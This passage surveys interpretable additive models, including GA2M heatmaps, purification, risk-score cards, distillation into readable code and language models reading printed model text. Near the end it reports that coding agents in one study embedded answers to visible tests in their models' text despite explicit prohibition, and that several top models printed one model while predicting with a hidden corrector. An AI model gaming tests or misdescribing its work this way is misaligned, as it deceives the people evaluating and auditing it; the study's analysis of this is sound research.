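If their data contain the same 24,508 patients that Chang and colleagues used, that is about three people. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation that the dip contains everyone whose ratio a doctor had not measured. The two groups may have prepared or binned the data differently. Until someone checks, it is less certain that the dip is a real jump than either paper alone suggests.

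An EBM's error bands may not show this range of curves. The bands come from bagging, which measures how much a curve changes when the same program is run on different samples of patients. The program selects the same kind of curve each time, so the bands can be narrow even when very different curves would predict just as well. In the example with x₂ = x₁², a spline program would give x₁ a nearly flat curve in every sample, so the band would be narrow and close to zero, although 3x₁² is an equally good curve for x₁.

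Zhong and colleagues saw this when they tried to map the Rashomon set by refitting EBMs and logistic regressions on many subsets of the data. The fitted models were often too similar to recover its shape. Bands that account for how the heights of different curves vary together can do better, and the spline bands in the California study were wide where features were related. ParamBoost's confidence intervals leave out this joint variation to simplify the calculation, so they can be too narrow where features are related.

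The Rashomon set doesn't replace error bands, however. The 7,012 models don't mean that the dip has a 70% chance of being real, because that share depends on the 1% margin and on how one samples the set. Data from more patients would narrow the error bands, but a margin fixed at 1% of the loss would still admit many different curves.

The set is more useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the choice of model. In a diabetes dataset, Zhong and colleagues computed the smallest and largest importance that each feature could have in any nearly best model, and glucose was the most important feature throughout. The curve for blood pressure jumped upwards at around 60 in their original model, but they needed only 0.04 seconds to find another model in the set whose curve never rises.

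## Can a model contain interactions and stay readable?

No set of one-feature curves can show that warm weather raises bicycle rentals more on days off than on working days. A model needs a term that depends on both features for that. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding a limited number of such terms to a generalized additive model, and called the result a GA2M:

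g(expected outcome) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum runs over the chosen pairs of features. Lou and colleagues argued that the model stays intelligible because readers can still view a function of two features as a heatmap, a grid with one feature along each side and a colour in each cell showing the function's value. InterpretML's EBM program is a fast implementation of their method.

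### How to read a heatmap

Suppose the hospital adds the number of medicines a patient takes to its readmission model. The new curve has heights of −0.3 for 0–4 medicines, +0.1 for 5–9 and +0.5 for ten or more. The hospital also adds a pair term for age and medicines, shown below as a heatmap with numbers instead of colours.

| Age | 0–4 medicines | 5–9 medicines | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
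| 60–74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 and over | −0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |

An 80-year-old on 12 medicines gets +0.5 from the age curve, +0.5 from the medicines curve and +0.2 from the heatmap.

A cell shows how far a combination departs from the sum of the two curves. The combination's risk depends on the total of the cell and both curves. The cell for patients under 60 on few medicines is positive, but their total of −0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.7 is the lowest in the grid.

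A reader also can no longer find the effect of taking more medicines from the medicines curve alone. On the curve, going from the lowest group to the highest adds 0.8 to the log-odds. With the heatmap included, the same change adds 0.5 for patients under 60, 0.8 for those aged 60–74 and 1.1 for those aged 75 or over. To find the effect of a feature in a GA2M, a reader has to combine its curve with every heatmap that contains it.

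This quickly becomes a lot of work. Twenty features make 190 pairs, and with 10 bins per feature, their heatmaps contain 19,000 numbers. At one number per second, reading the heatmaps would take more than five hours, while reading the 200 heights of the curves would take under four minutes. Each feature would appear in 19 heatmaps.

Lou and colleagues included 1,000 feature pairs in their own model for a dataset on ranking search results, and printed the ten heatmaps whose heights had the largest standard deviation. They described these plots as intelligible to experts, but the other 990 pairs also contributed to the predictions.

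### Choosing the pairs

Fitting a full function to every pair would be slow, so Lou and colleagues rank the pairs with a cheap substitute called FAST.

1. Fit the best model that uses only one-feature curves, and compute its residuals.
2. Take a pair of features and cut the range of each one in two, which divides the cases into four quadrants.
3. Predict the average residual in each quadrant, and compute the squared error.
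4. Try every combination of cuts, and use the lowest error as the pair's score.
5. Rank the pairs by score, and fit full pair terms to the residuals for the best ones only.

Suppose the four quadrants contain equal numbers of patients, with residuals of +1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and +1 in the bottom row. A cut on either feature alone leaves an average residual of zero on each side, so changing either feature's curve can't reduce the error. Adding each quadrant's average residual to its predictions removes the error completely.

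In their experiments, Lou and colleagues divided each feature into eight bins for this step, so a pair of features has only 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of cuts. The program keeps running totals, which let it compute all the averages after one pass through the data.

One test of FAST used 10,000 artificial cases with ten features, and 11 pairs of those features interacted. FAST ranked ten of these pairs at the top but placed a pair that did not interact above the eleventh. It took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the curves, while a more accurate method took almost a week. On harder problems with 100 features, FAST needed about a million cases to rank the pairs reasonably well.

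Correlated features can produce false interactions. If x₁ and x₂ interact and x₆ is almost a copy of x₁, then x₂ and x₆ will seem to interact as well. When Lou and colleagues tested this, the term for the false pair lost importance as training continued, so they consider a few extra pairs harmless.

FAST can also underestimate a real interaction because it makes only one cut per feature. If the residuals alternate between +1 and −1 like the squares of a four-by-four chessboard, the best pair of cuts accounts for only a ninth of their variance.

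### Same predictions, different main effects

Even after someone has chosen the pairs, the predictions don't determine how much of an effect belongs in the curves and how much in the heatmaps. Suppose that two medicines cause a reaction only in patients who take both. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for patients who take each medicine and 0 for the rest, so the reaction is x₁ × x₂. These three models all compute it exactly:

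| Version | Constant | Curve for each medicine (0, 1) | Pair term for neither, one, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No main effects | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Large main effects | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1, −1 |
| Centred | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 |

In the first version, neither medicine does anything by itself. A reader of the second might conclude that each medicine causes the reaction and that the combination is partly protective. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use this kind of example in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* to argue that such models give contradictory interpretations of the same function.

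The test for additivity gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in all three versions, because their predictions are the same. The medicines therefore interact in every version, and the versions differ only in the main effects that accompany the interaction.

Centring each term so that it averages zero works for curves, but it isn't enough here. In the first version, we could subtract 0.25 from every cell of the pair term and add 0.25 to the constant. If half the patients take each medicine, independently of the other, every term would average zero, but the model would still have no main effects.

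### Functional ANOVA and purification

The functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance, settles the matter with a stricter rule. It writes a function as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + a term for all the features together

and requires each term to average zero along each of its own features. For a heatmap, this means that every row and every column must average zero. Anything that a curve could express then has to be in a curve, and the heatmap keeps only what is left.

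Wassily Hoeffding introduced this kind of decomposition in 1948 for independent features. When features are independent, the main effect of a feature at a given value is the average prediction at that value minus the overall average. Patients who take the first medicine have an average reaction of 0.5, and the overall average is 0.25, so the main effect of taking it is +0.25. This method gives the centred version in the table.

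Giles Hooker extended the decomposition to correlated features in 2007. His version weights each cell by the share of cases in it, so every row and column must have a weighted average of zero. For a model made of steps, Lengerich and colleagues compute the result with a procedure they call purification:

1. Find the weighted average of each row of the heatmap, subtract it from that row, and add it to the curve of the row's feature.
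2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero.
4. Centre the curves, and move their averages into the constant.

Each step subtracts an amount from one term and adds it to another, so the model's predictions stay the same. If a model has interactions of three or more features, the procedure starts with the terms that involve the most features and works down to those with fewer.

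We can show how this works with the version without main effects. Its pair term has a row (0, 0) for patients who don't take the first medicine and a row (0, 1) for those who do. With equal weights, the rows average 0 and 0.5. We subtract these averages from the rows and use them as the first medicine's curve, so the second row becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25. Moving these averages to the second medicine's curve leaves the rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). We then centre the first medicine's curve by moving its average, 0.25, to the constant, which gives the centred version.

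The procedure takes more rounds when features are correlated. Suppose that 40% of patients take both medicines, 40% take neither and 10% take each one alone. Each round then reduces the imbalance to 36% of what it was. The procedure ends with a constant of 0.4, main effects of +0.25 for taking a medicine and −0.25 for not taking it, and a pair term of +0.1 for patients who take both or neither and −0.4 for those who take only one. Hoeffding's simple formula would give a main effect of +0.4 for taking the first medicine, because four-fifths of the patients who take it also take the second. In simulations with random tables, Lengerich and colleagues found that the first round removed nearly all the imbalance.

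If every patient took both medicines or neither, the solution would no longer be unique. We could move part of the effect between the main effects and the interaction without changing the model's fit to the data, just as we can between curves under exact concurvity.

### Why the patients matter

Because the averages depend on how common each combination is, purification can give different results for the same function. Suppose again that patients take the two medicines independently of each other, and let p be the share who take each one. The decomposition is then

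x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

and these are its values for three groups of patients:

| Share taking each medicine | Main effect (0, 1) | Pair term for neither, one, both | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01, +0.09 | 0.01, −0.09, 0.81 | 82% |
| 50% | −0.25, +0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 | 33% |
| 90% | −0.81, +0.09 | 0.81, −0.09, 0.01 | 5% |

The reaction happens under the same conditions in all three groups. It appears almost entirely as an interaction where both medicines are rare. Where nearly everyone takes both, each medicine seems to have a large effect of its own, because almost any patient who starts taking one is already taking the other.

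In a model without interactions, averaging over different patients only moves the whole curve up or down. Here it also changes the difference between two points on the curve, from 0.1 with the first group to 0.9 with the last. A plot of a purified main effect is therefore incomplete without a description of the patients used for the averages.

Purification changed the interpretation of several models that Lengerich and colleagues trained on real data. They fitted boosted trees with at most two features per tree to California house prices, and the heatmap for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean until they purified the model. In models of the COMPAS reoffending score, many main effects from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those from other additive models before purification, but agreed with them afterwards.

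The GA2M procedure fits the curves before the heatmaps, so purification usually has less to correct. On records of intensive care patients, purification hardly changed the model's age curve. But it considerably changed the curve for urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, and the curve's shape near a value of 50 depended on how the cells were weighted. Lengerich and colleagues tried weighting all cells equally, weighting them by their observed shares of the data, and mixing the two.

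They argue that the weights should come from the true data distribution, but concede that it is seldom known. Such weights make sense for describing effects in a particular population. A doctor who wants to know what a second medicine would do for one patient doesn't need to choose weights, and can instead compare the model's predictions for that patient with and without it.

### Simpler shapes for the heatmaps

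Purification makes the heatmaps unique but not simple. Koike (2026) complains in *BAM* that the functions in a typical GA2M have such irregular contours that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the subject. EBMs also include many heatmaps. In Koike's experiments, the default setting allowed five times as many pairs as features, or 100 heatmaps for a model with 20 features.

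BAM, short for bivariate additive model, drops the separate curves and adds up a small number of pair terms. Each term has a single peak or valley with roughly elliptical contours. Eight numbers describe its shape: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle, and a width in each of four directions. A model with 15 terms has 120 shape numbers, slightly more than the 100 numbers in a single 10-by-10 heatmap.

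Training also selects which features to pair. Each term starts with two weighted averages of all the features, and the weights gradually concentrate on a single feature in each average. If both averages end up with the same feature, the term becomes an ordinary curve. Because the result depends on the random starting values, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training loss.

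One BAM predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic with only three terms. The first has a peak for women in first class, the second a valley for older passengers in third class, and the third a peak for women without a sibling or spouse on board. For one passenger, the terms and the constant add up to

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92

on the log-odds scale, which is a survival probability of about 13%. Nearly all of the sum comes from the second term, so the reason for the low prediction is easy to find.

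The effect of being a woman is harder to find because it is spread over two terms. BAM has no separate main effects, and its formula doesn't require terms to average to zero, as the functional ANOVA does. Koike leaves uniqueness and concurvity to later work.

Koike compared a 15-term BAM with EBMs on six datasets. The first three rows show prediction error (lower is better), and the last three show AUC (higher is better).

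| Dataset | EBM, curves only | BAM, 15 terms | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Income | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike describes BAM's accuracy as comparable to that of standard GAMs. BAM was somewhat less accurate than the curves-only EBM on four of the six datasets, and on the diabetes data it did no better than logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.825. The gain on Titanic was much smaller than the variation between test samples. The clear success was on bicycle rentals, where a few well-chosen pairs of features removed a third of the error.

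Adding more terms generally made BAM more accurate, so a modeller can decide how much accuracy to give up for fewer plots. Koike didn't test whether people understand the simpler plots better, but a single peak is probably no harder to read than an irregular grid.

### Better pairs from an unreadable model

Another way to reduce the number of heatmaps is to choose the pairs more carefully. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabDistill, which selects interactions using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. TabDistill applies TabPFN to a dataset and hides different combinations of features to find which features jointly affect each prediction. It then counts how often each interaction appears and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM. TabPFN isn't readable, but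 the EBM makes the final predictions, and it is as readable as any other EBM with the same terms.

Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST on 79 small datasets. On each dataset, they ranked nine selection methods, seven of which were variants of their own. With a single interaction, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.8 for absolute error in predicting quantities, and FAST had 3.6. With eight interactions, the ranks were closer, at 4.2 and 4.9. For classification, FAST was slightly ahead on AUC when the models had five or six interactions. Average ranks don't show how large the improvements were.

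TabDistill can select interactions of three features, while FAST is limited to two, so the comparison doesn't only measure how well they choose pairs. In a model of used-car prices, TabDistill found an interaction between longitude, latitude and whether the car was a sport model. A reader would need one map for sport models and another for other cars. A term for three features with 10 bins each would contain 1,000 numbers.

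The choice of pairs can also be unstable. When Jia and colleagues selected eight interactions using a sample of 400 instead of 500, only 60% of FAST's choices stayed the same, compared with 75% of TabDistill's. Two readers with slightly different samples could therefore see quite different sets of heatmaps.

### Do sums lose information?

Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, think the problem lies with addition itself. Their method, Tensor Separation Learning or TSL, multiplies one-feature functions instead. Each stage of the model is the difference between two products,

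A₁(x₁) × A₂(x₂) × … × Aₚ(xₚ) − B₁(x₁) × B₂(x₂) × … × Bₚ(xₚ)

apart from a constant factor on each product, and the model adds up a few such stages. Every function is positive, so each curve shows where its feature makes a product larger or smaller.

They claim that this avoids an information loss inherent in additive views when interactions are strong. Their test case has three independent features and the outcome

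y = x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃)

plus a little noise. The averages of x₁², x₂ and 1 + x₃ are 1, −1 and 0. Because 1 + x₃ averages zero, the average prediction is zero at every value of x₁. A partial dependence plot for x₁ is therefore a flat line, even though x₁ has a strong effect. Liu and Hiabu add that positive and negative effects can also cancel in Shapley values.

The functional ANOVA of the same outcome, however, is

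y = −(1 + x₃) − (x₁² − 1)(1 + x₃) + (x₂ + 1)(1 + x₃) + (x₁² − 1)(x₂ + 1)(1 + x₃)

and it is exact. The curve for x₃ accounts for 10% of the variance, the heatmap for x₁ and x₃ for 21%, the heatmap for x₂ and x₃ for 23%, and the three-feature term for 46%. A model limited to pairs would lose that last 46%, though its first heatmap would still show that x₁ matters. The full decomposition loses nothing.

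So the claim is wrong about additive decompositions in general, since Liu and Hiabu write down an exact sum over all subsets of features. It does hold for sums that leave out the larger terms, which are the only sums people can plot. Products can also be much more compact. With 10 bins per feature, the three-feature term alone has 1,000 numbers, while a product of three curves needs only 30.

That advantage shrinks as a model needs more stages. With eight features, two stages have 32 curves and ten stages have 160. The stages also can't always be read separately. In a two-stage model of California house prices, the first stage had a longitude curve with peaks at Los Angeles and San Francisco and a latitude curve with a peak at the Bay Area. The product of these curves overestimated prices in the inland desert, where the longitude of Los Angeles meets the latitude of the Bay Area, and the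 second stage subtracted the excess.

In a product of curves, doubling one curve and halving another leaves every prediction unchanged. TSL removes this freedom by fixing the average logarithm of each curve, much as a GAM centres its curves. But if some combinations of features never occur, one curve can still be scaled up and another scaled down within separate regions of the data. Different training runs can produce different curves, and Liu and Hiabu call this non-uniqueness the method's main limitation.

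Liu and Hiabu tested TSL on 27 datasets, with a single split into training and test data for each. Among the readable models, TSL and the EBM were each the most accurate on five datasets, and an older product method was the most accurate on 13. Liu and Hiabu concede that the EBM is still stronger on largely additive problems.

TSL had one of its largest wins over the EBM on data about social mobility, with a typical error of 9.5 against the EBM's 20.2. Earlier research had found that this outcome is additive on a logarithmic scale. A GAM with a logarithmic link might therefore have done as well with only one curve per feature, since its predictions are also products of one-feature functions.

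## What does it take to read a model as source code?

Any trained model is a program, but an additive model is a program with a particularly convenient layout. The hospital's readmission model, before the hospital added the number of medicines, needs only three lines:

```
age_term      = -0.5 if age < 60, -0.1 if age < 75, +0.5 if age < 85, otherwise +0.9
diabetes_term = +0.72 if the patient has diabetes, otherwise -0.18
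log_odds      = -1.22 + age_term + diabetes_term
```

Each term is a separate function or table, and the last line returns their sum. A programmer can review, test or replace one term without touching the others. If someone changes the +0.5 to +0.6, the log-odds of every patient aged 75 to 84 rise by 0.1, and no other prediction changes. Version control would show that one number is different, and a reviewer could work out all the consequences from it. One patient from each age group is enough to test the age function, because diabetes can't affect its result.

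In the ensemble of a thousand trees, changing one number affects only the cases that reach a particular end point. To identify those cases, a reviewer has to work through as many as six questions about different features.

Additivity determines how editing a term will change the predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that they will improve. Training fits the heights of all the terms together, so if features are correlated, the other terms may no longer suit the edited one.

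### Scores that fit on a card

People wrote readable models as short programs long before they had computers to run them. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice to at least 1928, when Ernest Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. A modern example is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over each add one point, and an earlier stroke adds two. A patient with four points has a risk of 8.5%. The five yes-or-no inputs have only 32 possible combinations, so one person could test the whole program in a few minutes.

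A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, learn them from data instead. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × scoreᵢ)) + C₀ × number of features used

where yᵢ is +1 if the event happened to person i and −1 if it didn't. Every coefficient must be a small whole number, for example between −5 and 5. The first part is the loss used in logistic regression, so the score is on the log-odds scale. The penalty counts features and ignores the size of their coefficients, so it doesn't shrink the ones it keeps, as the lasso does. An earlier method, SLIM, counts wrong yes-or-no predictions instead of using the logistic loss. It suits decisions at one fixed threshold, but its scores don't come with probabilities.

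The modeller can add further requirements, such as using at most three age thresholds, or including a feature for men or one for women but not both. The search is hard because ten candidate features with 11 possible values each already allow about 26 billion cards. RiskSLIM keeps track of the best card found so far and of a lower limit that no card can beat. When the best card reaches that limit, it is provably the best one that satisfies the requirements. If it still predicts badly on the training data, the modeller knows that the requirements are too strict and that more searching won't help.

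It is tempting to skip the search, fit an ordinary logistic regression and round the result. Liu and colleagues show what can go wrong with the lasso coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. The lasso has already shrunk them, and rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so half the features disappear. If we multiply by 3 before rounding, we get 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which keeps the proportions much better. FasterRisk searches for a good multiplier m and divides by it again when it converts points to log-odds:

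log-odds = (points + constant)/m

FasterRisk first finds an accurate model with few features and unrounded coefficients. It then swaps features one at a time to collect other models that are nearly as good, and tries about 20 multipliers for each. It finishes within minutes, while RiskSLIM reached a 15-minute time limit on the COMPAS data for cards with more than two features. But FasterRisk doesn't prove that no better card exists.

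It produced these two cards for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant:

| Feature | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

A 67-year-old woman with an oval lesion and a well-defined margin gets −2 − 5 + 3 = −4 points on card A, which the table printed with the card converts to a risk of 13.8%. On card B, she gets −5 + 1 + 3 = −1 point, and the risk is 21.9%. The cards have almost the same AUC on held-out patients, 0.853 and 0.859. Both are easy to follow, but a doctor with only one of them wouldn't know that an equally good card gives a noticeably different risk.

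Even a card this small can differ from the function behind it. If the woman's lesion were irregular and spiculated, card A would give her 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 points. The last entry in the printed table, "5 or more", lists a risk of 71.4%, which is the formula's result for exactly 5 points. The other entries imply a multiplier of about 3.3, which gives a risk of about 89% for 9 points. A doctor using the card would therefore report a lower risk than a computer using the formula.

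Rules with unrounded coefficients are a looser version of the same idea. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) builds an additive model from rules about single features, with at most one low and one high threshold per numerical feature when predicting a category. In data on liver disease, one rule covers the 62 patients with a bilirubin level of at least 5.94. Of these patients, 58.1% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35.0% overall. A reader still needs the rule's coefficient to know what it adds to a prediction, because the percentage only describes the patients. A missing bilirubin value triggers no rule, so the model treats it like an unremarkable one.

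Zhao and Welsch also feed the rules into a random forest, an ensemble that averages many decision trees. On German credit data, this raises the AUC from 0.775 to 0.807. Each rule is as readable as before, but the forest can combine the rules in any way, and Zhao and Welsch acknowledge that the full model is no longer additive.

### Curves with a few control points

Most shape functions need more than a couple of thresholds. Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, a paper from Google, replace each function with a piecewise-linear curve. Such a curve is a list of control points joined by straight lines. Between two neighbouring points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), its height is

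y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) × (x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

and beyond the first or last point it stays flat. The curve can also apply a logarithm to the inputs before it draws the lines, which helps with features that have a few very large values.

The modeller starts with a trained additive model, in their case one made of boosted trees, and then converts one function at a time:

1. Compute the function's height for each case in the training data.
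2. Take up to 100 of the feature's values, spread evenly over the cases, as candidate positions for control points.
3. Add control points one by one, each time at the position that most reduces the squared difference between the curve and the function. For any set of positions, least squares gives the best heights.
4. Remove each point in turn and put it back in the best available position, until nothing changes.

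For a curve with five segments, there are more than a billion ways to choose six of the 100 positions, so the program doesn't try them all. Ravina and colleagues wanted each function to take less than about a second to fit, so that a modeller could test whether fewer segments would be enough.

The procedure relies on additivity. If the model is a sum of six functions and each converted function is off by at most 0.05, no prediction can be off by more than 0.3. If the converted model does worse than the original, the modeller can put the original functions back one at a time to find which converted function made it worse.

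Ravina and colleagues print part of a COMPAS model as a C++ function that predicts reoffending. It contains these numbers:

| Feature | Inputs and heights |
|---|---|
| Age | 18: 3.13, 21: 0.5914, 46: −0.7206 |
| Number of priors | 0: −0.8415, 1: −0.4452, 38: 2.146 |
| Length of stay | 0: −0.1855, 3: −0.04099, 4: 0.2443 |
| Charge degree (code) | 1: 0.0198, 2: −0.0384 |

Take a 21-year-old defendant with five priors, a length of stay of 3 and charge code 1. Three of the heights are already in the table. The number of priors lies between two control points, and the code specifies the transformation log(1 + x) for this feature, so the height is

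−0.4452 + 2.5912 × (log 6 − log 2)/(log 39 − log 2) = 0.513

and the four terms add up to

0.591 + 0.513 − 0.041 + 0.020 = 1.083

A reader who overlooked the transformation would get −0.165 for the priors instead of 0.513, which would roughly halve the predicted odds. The paper's listing leaves out the other features, so 1.083 is only part of the defendant's score.

Still, these few numbers are enough for a useful review. An 18-year-old without priors gets 3.13 − 0.84 = 2.29 from the first two terms, while a 46-year-old with 38 priors gets only −0.72 + 2.15 = 1.43. A reviewer might well want to know how many 18-year-olds the 3.13 is based on. The code doesn't include that count, so the reviewer would need the training data or a plot with a histogram.

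In 2021, the conversion reduced accuracy only slightly on four datasets. The table gives results for trees that can combine features, the additive model of trees, and that model's five-segment curves.

| Dataset | Trees with interactions | Additive trees | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (AUC, higher is better) | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.743 |
| FICO credit data (error, lower is better) | 3.128 | 3.495 | 3.494 |
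| Web search (ranking quality, higher is better) | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.441 |
| Chrome Web Store (ranking quality, higher is better) | 0.461 | 0.460 | 0.454 |

Training five-segment curves directly worked less well, scoring 0.405 on the web search data. Trees were better for learning the shape, although curves represent it more compactly.

Two erratic functions caused about half the loss on the Chrome Web Store data. Ravina and colleagues suggest that such a loss often reflects behaviour in the original model that no human could interpret, and that it should make people doubt whether the original is transparent. That may be right here, but the data are private, so outsiders can't check. The dip in the intensive care curve at a PF ratio of 332 also looked erratic until Chang and colleagues traced it to missing values that had been filled in.

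Ravina and colleagues call the common claim that an additive model's shape plots describe it exactly "narrowly true" but misleading in general. A plot may show every small jump, but they argue that people tend to ignore the jumps and remember a smooth trend, and that two people may remember different trends. They didn't test this on readers, though it is plausible for a curve with hundreds of steps. They propose simplifying the function itself so that readers have less to ignore.

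Reading a model as source code works only if the simplified curves also make the predictions. Then a reviewer examines the program that runs, and an organisation can set limits in advance, such as five segments per curve and four significant digits per number. If the organisation published the curves but kept using the trees to make predictions, the code would only approximate the model in use.

### Language models as readers

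Language models can now read such text too, and additive structure helps by letting them read a large model one curve at a time. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, converted the curves of several GAMs to lists of intervals and heights and gave them to GPT-4. One model of pneumonia deaths took up 43,592 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, and their version of GPT-4 could handle only about 32,000 at once. But no single curve needed more than 2,345 tokens, so they could ask about each curve separately and combine the summaries afterwards.

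GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 monotonic curves and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 cases. It also wrongly described 9 of 50 other curves as monotonic, though most of those 9 were close to it. GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly. Both models are old, and a few lines of ordinary code could answer all three questions without error. The results are mainly useful for checking whether GPT-4's longer comments could be based on the curves at all.

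A language model might also answer from memory, since it has probably seen plenty of text about women surviving the Titanic. To test this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the heights for men and women in a model of Titanic survival. GPT-4 reported that being male raised the odds of survival and called this counterintuitive. Its description of a model of iris flowers also changed when the researchers turned the curves upside down. The researchers call this evidence far from conclusive and recommend treating the answers as suggestions for a human expert to verify.

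Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, used a language model's answers to design new models. They wrote 200 tests of how well a language model can work from a fitted model's printed text. In each test, a program generates artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and fits a model to them. GPT-4o receives the model's text and a question, but not the data or the model itself. It may have to compute a prediction, say how much the prediction changes when an input rises, or find the input that gives a certain prediction. Other questions are about which features matter, where the output peaks, or whether the model is short enough to compute in ten steps.

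Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, then tried to improve on existing models. An agent edited a program that fits a model and prints a description of it, looked at the results and tried again. It aimed for models that predict well on 65 real datasets and pass 43 of the tests. Singh and colleagues kept the other 157 tests to check the results. Nine runs produced 467 new models.

Linear regression passed 69% of the held-out tests. EBMs passed only 49% in a separate check, probably because their long tables are hard to work through. TabPFN, the pretrained network that TabDistill uses to select interactions, was the most accurate of the existing models but passed 17%. It has no short formula to print, so some of those passes were presumably lucky guesses.

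Several of the new models looked better on both counts. One, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the tests and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. Singh and colleagues also gave ten of the new models to agents that analyse data, and compared the agents' reports with analyses by human experts on 13 datasets. GPT-4o graded the reports out of ten. The average grade rose from 4.4 to 7.5 for the weakest agent and from 8.1 to 8.7 for the strongest. Prompts that recommended other interpretability packages made little difference.

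Some of the new models did much better on the 43 tests that the agents could see than on the held-out ones. When Singh and colleagues looked at the text of these models, they often found answers to the tests, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden. Among the remaining models, scores on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.65, but removing the worst mismatches inflates this figure.

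The scores also depend on which language model reads the text. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, the scores of EBMs and TabPFN fell to about zero, and HingeEBM's fell to 50%. Singh and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. When they repeated the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the best new models passed 71 to 73% of the held-out tests, only slightly more than linear regression. The study didn't test human readers, who might find quite different text easy to read.

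### When the text is not the model

HingeEBM's text doesn't fully describe how it makes predictions, which is a more serious problem than cheating on the tests. HingeEBM first fits a model with kinked lines, then fits an EBM to the remaining errors if this explains more than 10% of their variance. It predicts with the sum of the two, but the text leaves out the EBM and reduces each kinked line to a single slope.

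Singh and colleagues demonstrate this on data where the effect of x₂ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above. The text reads

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

under the heading "Ridge Regression", which isn't the method that produced it. For a case with x₀ = 0, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −2, the text gives −3.19, while the correct value is −0.6. The actual prediction is presumably much closer to −0.6, because the hidden EBM is there to correct such errors. The paper describes 1.54 as roughly the average effect of x₂, but it is really the slope for positive values. If half the values are negative, the average slope is about 0.9.

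HingeEBM is one of several such cases. The table lists seven of the ten new models that Singh and colleagues highlight. The rank measures relative accuracy on the 65 datasets, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Model | Tests passed | Rank | Predictor missing from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 71% | 0.19 | EBM that corrects errors |
| HybridGAM | 68% | 0.29 | Random forest that corrects errors |
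| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 71% | 0.29 | Mixture of ensembles and a linear model |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 80% | 0.36 | Boosted trees |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 76% | 0.48 | None mentioned |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | 73% | 0.58 | None mentioned |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 71% | 0.59 | None mentioned |

The four models with a hidden predictor are the most accurate in the table, and one of them also has the highest test score. So a good part of the apparent progress comes from printing one model and predicting with another. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat designing the text as a separate task from designing the predictor, and note that agents in different runs arrived at the same trick.

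The tests can miss the gap because they use artificial data, often generated from simple formulas. If the formula is a straight line, HingeEBM has little left to correct, and its text may be nearly exact. On a messy real dataset, the hidden correction may account for much more of the prediction. Some reference answers also come from the formula that generated the data rather than the fitted model, so an answer can pass without matching the model's prediction.

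On a mortgage dataset, HingeEBM's text gave the agents a small coefficient for gender, and their reports improved. But if the hidden EBM also uses gender, the printed coefficient shows only part of the model's response to it. To find out whether two applicants who differ only in gender get different predictions, an auditor would have to run the model on both.

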